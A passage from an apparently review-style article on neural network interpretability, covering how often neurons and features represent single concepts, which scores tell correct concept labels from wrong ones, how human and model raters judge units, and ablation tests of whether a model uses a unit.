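The essay also disputes the evidence from Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that left its size and training data unchanged. Smaller versions of the improved network had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This is strong evidence against superposition as the reason the original neurons were hard to interpret, because under superposition, networks with fewer neurons should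 mix more unrelated concepts.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neuron's role in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest. The researchers agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly weak test of purity, because random text is usually about something unrelated. A description that mentioned only birds might pass even if the neuron responded specifically to beaks.

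Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that each neuron adds the same fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

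One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron therefore mixes two concepts if the vocabulary of concepts consists of topics, but stands for one if it consists of words that the model is about to produce.

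*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses only neurons to reproduce an earlier analysis of learned features, but acknowledges that neurons tend to be less interpretable than such features.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that within a model, some neurons come closer than others to standing for one concept each. They ran the same inputs through separately trained models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, and their shared neurons were more selective. But the number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, in proportion to the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many shared ones, and their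 share of all neurons would fall by at least half.

The other neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful concepts get their own neurons and the rest share neurons. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate, unless many of the less selective neurons have a main function that a person would recognise.

### Why the estimates differ

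The studies of language models differ in both the unit they examine and the source of the concepts.

| Study | Unit | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Coordinate of the hidden state, or autoencoder feature | Fixed labels |
| Hu and colleagues | Autoencoder feature | Fixed list of sememes |
| Cammarata | One sign of a neuron | What the neuron's activations seem to share |
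| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron, mainly its strong activations | The neuron's role in the computation |
| Shone and Dunlap | Neuron's contribution to the output | What the added vector represents |

These studies use "neuron" in two senses. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap studied neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies an activation function to each neuron separately. Fereidouni and colleagues studied coordinates of the hidden state, also called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Single units have no special status without an activation function applied to each one separately, as Godfrey and colleagues found in image networks. Finding that a residual stream coordinate mixes several concepts is therefore little evidence about MLP neurons.

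Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is common in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference between concepts. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream solve a real problem even if most MLP neurons are free of superposition.

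Purity also depends on whether the measure separates a neuron's positive and negative poles. A neuron that is strongly positive for beaks and strongly negative for wheels has two clean poles, but its purity is only 0.5 if both signs count as active. If 90% of poles stand mainly for one concept, then between 80% and 90% of neurons stand mainly for one concept at each pole. Many of those neurons may still stand for two concepts in total.

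Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Purity would be much lower if it were measured over every activation above zero. However, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence through the top and bottom 3% of their activations, which is a good reason to concentrate on those. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold and on what counts as "one thing".

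The most important difference is when researchers choose the concept. Nauta and colleagues' definition of covariate homogeneity requires a concept chosen in advance. Cammarata's auditors could look at "diy" and "do it yourself" and then decide that they belong together, whereas Hu and colleagues had to use the sememes already in HowNet. A neuron can easily have one describable function without matching any entry on such a list. The 90% therefore supports the claim that most neurons are understandable, but it is not an estimate of how many would score highly on covariate homogeneity.

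Even if each neuron stands for one concept, a prediction may involve too many neurons for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

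## Which scores tell a right concept label from a wrong one?

A unit that detects beaks will also match "head" and "hooked beak" to some degree, and different scores can favour different labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores by damaging correct labels and checking whether each score fell. Only five clearly passed.

### One unit, four labels

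Oikarinen and colleagues write every score as a function of two lists, each with one entry per input. The activation vector *a* contains the unit's activations. The concept vector *c* has a 1 for each input that shows the concept and a 0 for the others, or a probability if the labels are uncertain. Many scores also use *B(a)*, which replaces the strongest activations with 1 and the rest with 0. The product *B(a) · c* is then the number of active inputs that show the concept, and three familiar scores differ only in what they divide it by:

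Purity = B(a) · c / Σ B(a)

Coverage = B(a) · c / Σ c

IoU = B(a) · c / [Σ B(a) + Σ c − B(a) · c]

Correlation needs no threshold, because it uses the activations themselves:

Correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *ā* and *c̄* are averages, and *σₐ* and *σ_c* are standard deviations.

Suppose six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active on the first three, so *B(a)* is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

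| Label | Concept vector | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Purity is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and coverage is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU singles out "pet" as the right label. Correlation ranks "pet" above "dog" (0.71) and "cat" (0.45), but it is undefined for "animal" because that label applies to every image and so doesn't vary.

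Oikarinen and colleagues call purity "recall" and coverage "precision". They reverse the usual classification names because they treat the label as a prediction of whether the unit is active, whereas someone using the unit as a beak detector treats the unit as a prediction of the label. Anyone comparing their tables with other work has to swap the two names.

### Removing correct labels and adding wrong ones

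The first test removes each correct label with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second adds wrong labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight groups of units from image classifiers, bird concept detectors and GPT-2 language models. They counted a fall in a score only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units on average in each test, both on real units and in simulations of perfect ones. The table gives the results for real units.

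| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Purity | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The first five scores passed. AUPRC is the area under the curve of purity against coverage as the threshold varies. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, including those where both are absent.

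Purity never fell in the second test because a broader label can't lower it, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Coverage is instead unreliable when labels are removed at random. This takes away the same proportion of active and inactive inputs on average, so coverage rises about as often as it falls.

This table uses two versions of AUC. "AUC" measures how well the label separates active inputs from inactive ones, and "inverse AUC" measures how well the activation separates inputs with the concept from those without it. AUC is poor at detecting labels that are too broad, and inverse AUC is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow.

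Real labels are seldom wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried narrower and broader classes from WordNet. The five scores still passed, and purity again never fell when the label became broader.

F1 and IoU did poorly in one case, the final layer of a network trained on Places, where they fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing. A strict activation threshold could cause this. If a unit is active on ten of 1,000 beaks and on nothing else, its IoU is 0.0100. With half the labels missing, its IoU is 5/505, or 0.0099, a fall too small to count. When the active region is much smaller than the concept, IoU is almost the same as coverage and has the same weakness.

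### Why rare concepts matter

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a pelican, and a unit is active on exactly those 100. Wrongly labeling 100 other images as pelicans lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the unit is inactive and the label is absent on the remaining 99,800 images, which all count as agreement.

Simulations of perfect units show the same pattern. The table shows how much each score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, falls after the number of labels doubles.

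| Score | Concept in 10% of inputs | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Accuracy and AUC are adequate for common concepts, but for rare ones they barely distinguish a perfect label from one that is wrong half the time. This problem affects much of the current research, because each ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of the images and designers of sparse autoencoders deliberately make features rare.

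When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, AUC fell every time on the units of a concept bottleneck model for birds, but only 30% of the time on the output units of an ImageNet classifier. The bird concepts they used each appear in at least 5% of the photographs, so a test on birds can hide how often AUC misses wrong labels.

Sampling can also make a good score unreliable. To save money, researchers who study language models often calculate correlation on a sample that is half top activations and half random inputs. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60% of units when wrong labels were added. If wrong labels affect 0.1% of inputs, 25 random inputs have about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Chiaburu and colleagues' score for autoencoder features probably has the same weakness, because it uses five strongly activating images and five random ones.

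### Units whose function is known

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units with a known correct label, such as the output unit for "goldfish" in an image classifier. They scored and ranked every combination of unit and label, then measured how consistently the correct ones came first. A result of 1 means that every correct combination ranked above every wrong one. The table gives averages over ten settings.

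| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Purity | 0.67 |

Correlation probably did better than F1 and IoU because it uses the full range of activations, and no single threshold suits every unit. Coverage came close to F1 even though it failed a test. Most wrong labels in this comparison were other classes, so a score could do well without recognising labels that are too narrow.

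Purity did much worse when the candidates included broad classes. In one such setting, with ground-truth labels for an ImageNet classifier, it scored 0.08, compared with 0.88 for F1 and 0.94 for correlation. With labels from another model, purity scored 0.58.

This ranking doesn't show one flaw of cosine similarity, its sensitivity to a constant added to every activation. Adding 1 to every activation of some bird concept units reduced its result from about 0.9 to below 0.05, although the next layer of a network could easily cancel such a constant. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the average first.

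Most of these units are output units, each trained to match one concept. Hidden units may behave differently, so the ranking of the scores is less certain than the failures in the label tests.

F1 and IoU share a row because they rank labels identically. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), which always rises with IoU. Averaging the two scores over several units can produce different rankings, however. Two units with an IoU of 0.5 each have an average IoU of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.67. Two others with IoUs of 1 and 0.04 have a higher average IoU (0.52) but a lower average F1 (0.54).

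### What this implies for prototype purity

The purity score used for PIP-Net, based on a prototype's ten best patches, has the same form as the purity in these tests. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test prototypes, but the formula implies that extra labels can never lower this score either, so it can't show that a label is too general. A prototype that responds only to hooked beaks would still have perfect purity for "beak".

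CUB-200-2011 already marks the beak in every photograph where it is visible, so researchers could report coverage for these prototypes without any new annotation. Without such labels, coverage is expensive to measure. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check every image for one unit and one label would cost about $600. Showing raters only the top images is far cheaper but measures only purity.

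Raters also make mistakes, and the online workers in their study were wrong about 13% of the time. With 100 pelicans among 100,000 images, workers with that error rate would correctly mark 87 pelicans and wrongly mark about 13,000 other images. The researchers reduced the cost to $0.72 per unit and label by choosing the most informative images, correcting for that choice, and combining the ratings with a statistical model of the errors.

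They then measured the correlation between labels and activations for 200 units in two image networks. The best of five labelling methods averaged between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the network and the statistical model. Rater errors may partly explain these low correlations, but the labels evidently describe a unit's overall activations much less well than perfect purity on a few top images would suggest.

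### The choice of images changes the label

A unit can score well and still get different labels on different photographs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, first with ADE20k and then with Pascal, both part of Broden. Of the network's units, 123 passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets.

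| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | Autobus (0.067) | Bus (0.200) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | Television (0.086) |

The labels were very different for 60 units according to the main text, and for 69 according to the appendix. Only seven of the 69 passed the cut-off for both concepts, so units that respond to both explain few of the disagreements.

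The collections differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of images with dogs and 1% of the others. Its purity for "dog" would be 0.92 on Pascal and 0.31 on ADE20k, and its IoU would be 0.84 and 0.30, although the unit behaves the same way on both. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the model's training data. Reports of a purity score should also give the concept's frequency in the collection.

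A label can also depend on which images are in a collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) tests this by drawing 100 new sets from the same images, with repeats allowed, and labelling the unit again on each. If "beak" wins 60 times and "head" 35 times, the method reports both labels. In the paper's experiments, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels using a model that links images and text. Every set comes from the same collection, so this procedure wouldn't reveal a disagreement like the one between ADE20k and Pascal.

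They also derive a limit on the error from using a sample. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured score is within *r* of its true value:

r = √[ln(2/δ) / 2m]

For purity, *m* is the number of inputs that activate the unit. For IoU, it is the number that activate the unit or show the concept. At 95% confidence, *r* is 0.04 when *m* is 1,000 but 0.43 when *m* is ten, so even millions of images help little if the unit is rarely active and the concept rarely appears. *r* also grows with the number of candidate labels, because each label could match by chance. When *m* is 1,000, testing all 1,197 Broden concepts raises *r* from 0.04 to 0.07.

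### What chance alone would produce

Lucky matches can greatly inflate a unit's purity. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each appear in 20% of patches, and a unit is active on ten random patches. Its expected purity is 0.2 for any one concept but about 0.55 for the best match among the 100. A fair baseline therefore requires repeating the whole search for the best label, for example after shuffling the unit's activations among the inputs.

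*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises this concern about the small positive IoU scores common in Network Dissection. It introduces INVERT, a labelling method that scores labels by AUC instead. The Mann–Whitney test then gives the probability of a difference in activation at least this large if activation were unrelated to the concept. This guards against random labels, but with enough images even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The test should also account for the number of labels tried.

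To find out whether the model learned anything, researchers need to compare it with an untrained network, because shuffling doesn't show this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They then had a language model describe the features and scored how well the descriptions fitted. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so some of its features can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing.

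*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also found that scores of this kind were only slightly higher for a trained model than for a random one. The trained model did clearly better on most measures based on labelled concepts. These measures may therefore be better at detecting what a network has learned, but confirming this for a particular score requires a comparison with a random network.

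### Scoring a label with generated images

A method that writes its own labels may produce one that no dataset contains, such as "rusty bicycle wheel". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests such a label by using an image generator to make pictures of it, then comparing the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, here the share of pairs of one generated image and one control photograph in which the generated image has the higher activation. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control set.

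Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on output units with known labels, in four ImageNet classifiers. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The random-label scores give a chance level for hidden units, whose correct labels are unknown. Labels from MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, so some of these averages were no better than chance. In a ResNet18, labels from INVERT and CLIP-Dissect both averaged 0.93. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, since labels such as "white areas" are hard to turn into pictures.

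Both CoSy scores fail the test with missing labels. If a unit detects all beaks, generated pictures of pelican beaks will activate it as reliably as pictures of beaks in general, so "pelican beak" can score as highly as "beak". The AUC, which is the "inverse" version in the label tests, decreased for only 53% of units, and the difference in averages decreased for 60%.

Replacing these scores with IoU would not help. Some control photographs also show beaks, but CoSy counts them as images without the concept, so IoU would penalise even the correct label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests measuring coverage on generated images and purity on real ones, and combining them into an F1 score. "Pelican beak" would then lose points on the real images, because many of the unit's strongest activations would be on other birds.

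## Do people see the concept that the score reports?

Annotation-based scores save effort by using labels collected in advance instead of asking a person to judge each unit. This works only if people who look at a unit would accept the label the score assigns. Bau and colleagues checked this for Network Dissection, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. Online workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions.

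### Rating the labels

An earlier study had collected human-written descriptions of the same units. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if the workers agreed with its description. A second group of workers then rated those descriptions again, which gives a benchmark for the automatic labels.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
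|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% in the fifth layer is a share of only the 194 interpretable units, so the workers confirmed an automatic label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units.

In the first layer, automatic labels score 45 percentage points below human ones. People could describe these units, so the units were not meaningless. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the units well. The same problem appears in the fourth layer, where a person described one unit as "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

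The activation threshold may add to the gap. Colours and textures dominate the first layer, and because the threshold leaves each unit with only a small active region, the unit's IoU with a widespread colour is low. A rarer texture that partly matches a "red" unit could therefore score higher than "red".

### Finding the odd one out

A rater who sees a proposed label may accept it too readily, so the intruder test shows no label. People see several patches that match a unit and one that doesn't, and pick the one that doesn't belong.

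*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) used the intruder test on clusters of image segments. The method cuts images of one class, such as police vans, into segments, groups the segments that an image network represents similarly, and removes outliers. Thirty participants answered 15 questions about these clusters and 15 about concepts from Broden. Each question had six images, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for the clusters and 97% for the Broden concepts.

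Nauta and Seifert suspect that the test is too easy. If five patches show beaks and the sixth shows a wheel, almost anyone will pick the wheel, even if the cluster's weaker matches include legs. They suggest showing weaker matches, or using an intruder with a low but non-zero similarity to the prototype, such as a twig. The answers would show where people draw the boundary of the concept.

A unit that mixes concepts can also pass the intruder test. If three of its patches show beaks, two show legs and the intruder shows a wheel, people can pick out the wheel because it is the only patch that doesn't match any other.

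Ghorbani and colleagues also asked participants to describe sets of four segments in one word. On average, 56% of the answers were the most common word or a synonym, and 77% were among the two most common. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They apparently saw the same thing but described it at different levels of detail. Agreeing on a word is much harder than finding the intruder, but it is a more relevant test because covariate homogeneity requires a concept that people can name.

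Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, made the intruder test harder for sparse autoencoder features in a small language model. Each question had four passages that activated a feature and one intruder that activated only other features. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so most questions used activations well below the maximum. They took the test themselves and picked the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. When the four passages came from the strongest tenth, they were right 78% of the time. A test that used only the strongest activations would have made the features look more consistent than they are.

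### Predicting which image activates a unit

People who understand a unit should be able to predict its behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in Inception v1. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

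One of the two new photographs was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least, which made the task as easy as possible. Someone who mistook a beak unit for a "bird" unit would probably still choose correctly, because the less activating photograph would seldom show a bird.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to test whether larger models have more understandable units. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about a million to 400 million images. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither more parameters nor more training images helped. People did slightly worse on units from the newest designs than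 on those from GoogLeNet (Inception v1), which was almost a decade old.

For two networks, they also made the task harder by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder one. The 80% therefore measures how well people understand a unit's most extreme activations.

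In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the vision transformer, 83% to 80%. Subtracting the 60.0% and 53.6% baselines puts the vision transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

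### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Participants studied a sparse autoencoder feature through nine strongly activating images, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active on a new image, or described the feature and rated their confidence. In the table, a score of 50 corresponds to clicking a spot with average activation, and 100 to clicking the most active spot. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions, measured with a language model.

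| Network | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which was trained on class labels, did better on both tasks than the four general-purpose networks of the same size. It also did better than the smaller ViT-S, but one comparison isn't enough to show that size helps. Accuracy on image classification did not predict the results, although with only six networks, only a very strong relationship would be detectable.

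DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest pointing score and the lowest agreement. If people had been asked only whether they understood the features, DINOv2 would have ranked first.

Networks whose features were active in small regions did better on both tasks. This may not help predict which units within a network people will understand, because the 2023 study found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did.

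### Automating the two-choice task

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements. Their Machine Interpretability Score estimates the probability of choosing the correct photograph:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

*Δ₊* is how much more the strongly activating photograph resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones. *Δ₋* is the same difference for the weakly activating photograph. The constant *α* adjusts the confidence, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose the first photograph has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the two sets of examples, and the second has 0.3 and 0.4. Then *Δ₊* is 0.4 and *Δ₋* is −0.1, so *Δ₊* − *Δ₋* is positive and *p* is above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20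 such tasks.

The score correlated with human accuracy across units at 0.80. Each unit's human accuracy is based on only about 30 answers, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to select the untested units in two networks that it predicted would be easiest and hardest for people. New participants' accuracy on those units confirmed the prediction, correlating with the score at 0.85.

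This let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). In a ResNet-50, the score peaked after the first round of training and then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect this is because more complex detectors replace simple ones for colours and shapes.

GoogLeNet ranked first, although according to Cammarata almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The averages exclude each network's last layer, and choosing between two extreme photographs is much easier than explaining what a neuron does. The score also includes the weakly activating examples from the human task, so it probably rewards elimination too. Like the Monosemanticity Score, it is based on image similarity and doesn't identify a concept.

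### Language models as raters

Paulo and Belrose gave their intruder questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its accuracy across features correlated with theirs at 0.85. On a smaller set of features, the two people's accuracies correlated with each other at 0.87, and the model's correlated with one person's at 0.86 and the other's at 0.69. The choice of model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.64.

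*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested whether a language model could judge which of three sets of text matched a feature's description. On 100 features, the model passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any of three graduate students. The test made some allowance for the model being cheaper than a person.

The evidence for images is more mixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, used a vision-language model as an extra rater. In four of five experiments with three human raters, the model's labels matched each person's about as often as the people's labels matched one another's. But the model labeled a reflection as gone in 16 of 85 images, while the human rater did so in 44. Using the model's labels can also change an experiment's conclusion, even when average agreement is high. In another experiment, an effect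 of 7.9 percentage points shrank to 2.5 under the model's labels and was no longer statistically significant.

*VisionQ* (2026) asked vision-language models to compare the outputs of computer vision methods on a specific criterion. The best model agreed with experts 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. Most of that agreement remained when the models were asked only for an overall preference, so they made little use of the criterion. If models judge units the same way, a model asked whether a unit's patches show beaks might mostly report how alike the patches look.

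The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues is a more direct test because it concerns labels for image units. They used SigLIP, which matches images with text, to estimate which images showed each concept, and compared the results with workers' answers. For a vision transformer, the two sources gave the same ranking of five labelling methods. For a ResNet-50, one method was fourth using SigLIP but second using the workers' answers, although its lead over third place was within the margin of error. SigLIP therefore seems good enough to find the best labelling method, but not to settle close comparisons.

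### When annotations are enough

Oikarinen and colleagues also used SigLIP to score Network Dissection's labels. The average correlation with the units' activations was 0.12 for the ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the vision transformer, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method that assigns one concept per unit. Both networks had learned to classify ImageNet images, and Broden lacks many of the animal species that their late layers probably detect. Workers accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer, but that network had learned to classify scenes, which Broden covers well.

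Annotation-based scores can therefore replace raters only when the vocabulary suits both the network and the layer. A simple check is to ask people to describe a sample of units in their own words, then count how many descriptions have an equivalent in the vocabulary. If most do, annotations are better than raters for measuring coverage, which takes a lot of work to check by hand.

The annotations also have to record the differences that people notice. Otherwise a unit can score well and still look mixed to people, as Michalski and colleagues' prototypes did, probably because the labels ignored colour. A low score is an even less reliable substitute for human judgement, since people may recognise a concept that nobody annotated, such as the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found. Researchers should therefore show low-scoring units to people before calling them mixed, and include weaker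 activations as well as the strongest.

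## Does the model use a unit for the concept it matches?

A unit can match "beak" perfectly and have no effect on the model's output. Homogeneity scores compare a unit's activations with labels, and neither depends on what the later layers do with the unit. If all of a beak unit's outgoing weights were set to zero, its purity, coverage and IoU would stay the same, even though removing the unit would not change the output.

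Even if removing a unit changes the output, the matched concept may not be the reason. The beak unit in the earlier example is active on eight beaks and two legs. Suppose a unit in the next layer is active only when both the beak unit and a separate leg unit are active, and the network uses the beak unit for nothing else. The beak unit then affects the output only on the two leg patches, even though its label is correct for 80% of the patches that activate it.

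### Coherence and correctness

Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating coherence and correctness separately. In their example, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow. An explanation that points to the snow is correct but clashes with what people expect.

A unit can match a concept perfectly even if the classifier doesn't use that unit. Suppose the classifier has one unit for snow and another for pointed ears, both with perfect homogeneity, but its output depends only on the snow unit. An explanation that mentions both units would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

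Testing correctness requires an intervention. For explanations that score input features, Nauta and colleagues describe a test that deletes one feature and checks whether the output changes as much as the score implies. The equivalent for a unit is ablation, which means switching the unit off. Under Freiesleben's definition, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction.

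### Switching off units in a classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set some of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

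| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and switching off just these four reduced accuracy on that scene to 64.0%. The pattern was similar for other scenes. Switching off the 20 most important units for a scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

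Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance and looked at their labels afterwards, so the ski resort result shows that important units can match sensible concepts. It is not evidence that well-matched units are important. In this layer, though, units with a large effect on many kinds of scene tended to match their concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units that mattered for one kind or none.

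Freiesleben is less convinced, citing *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a follow-up to Network Dissection. In that study, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably do little harm to its recognition of airplanes. This inference is weak because units that share a concept can substitute for one another, so removing one may do almost nothing even if removing all of them would severely impair recognition.

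### Switching units off and on in an image generator

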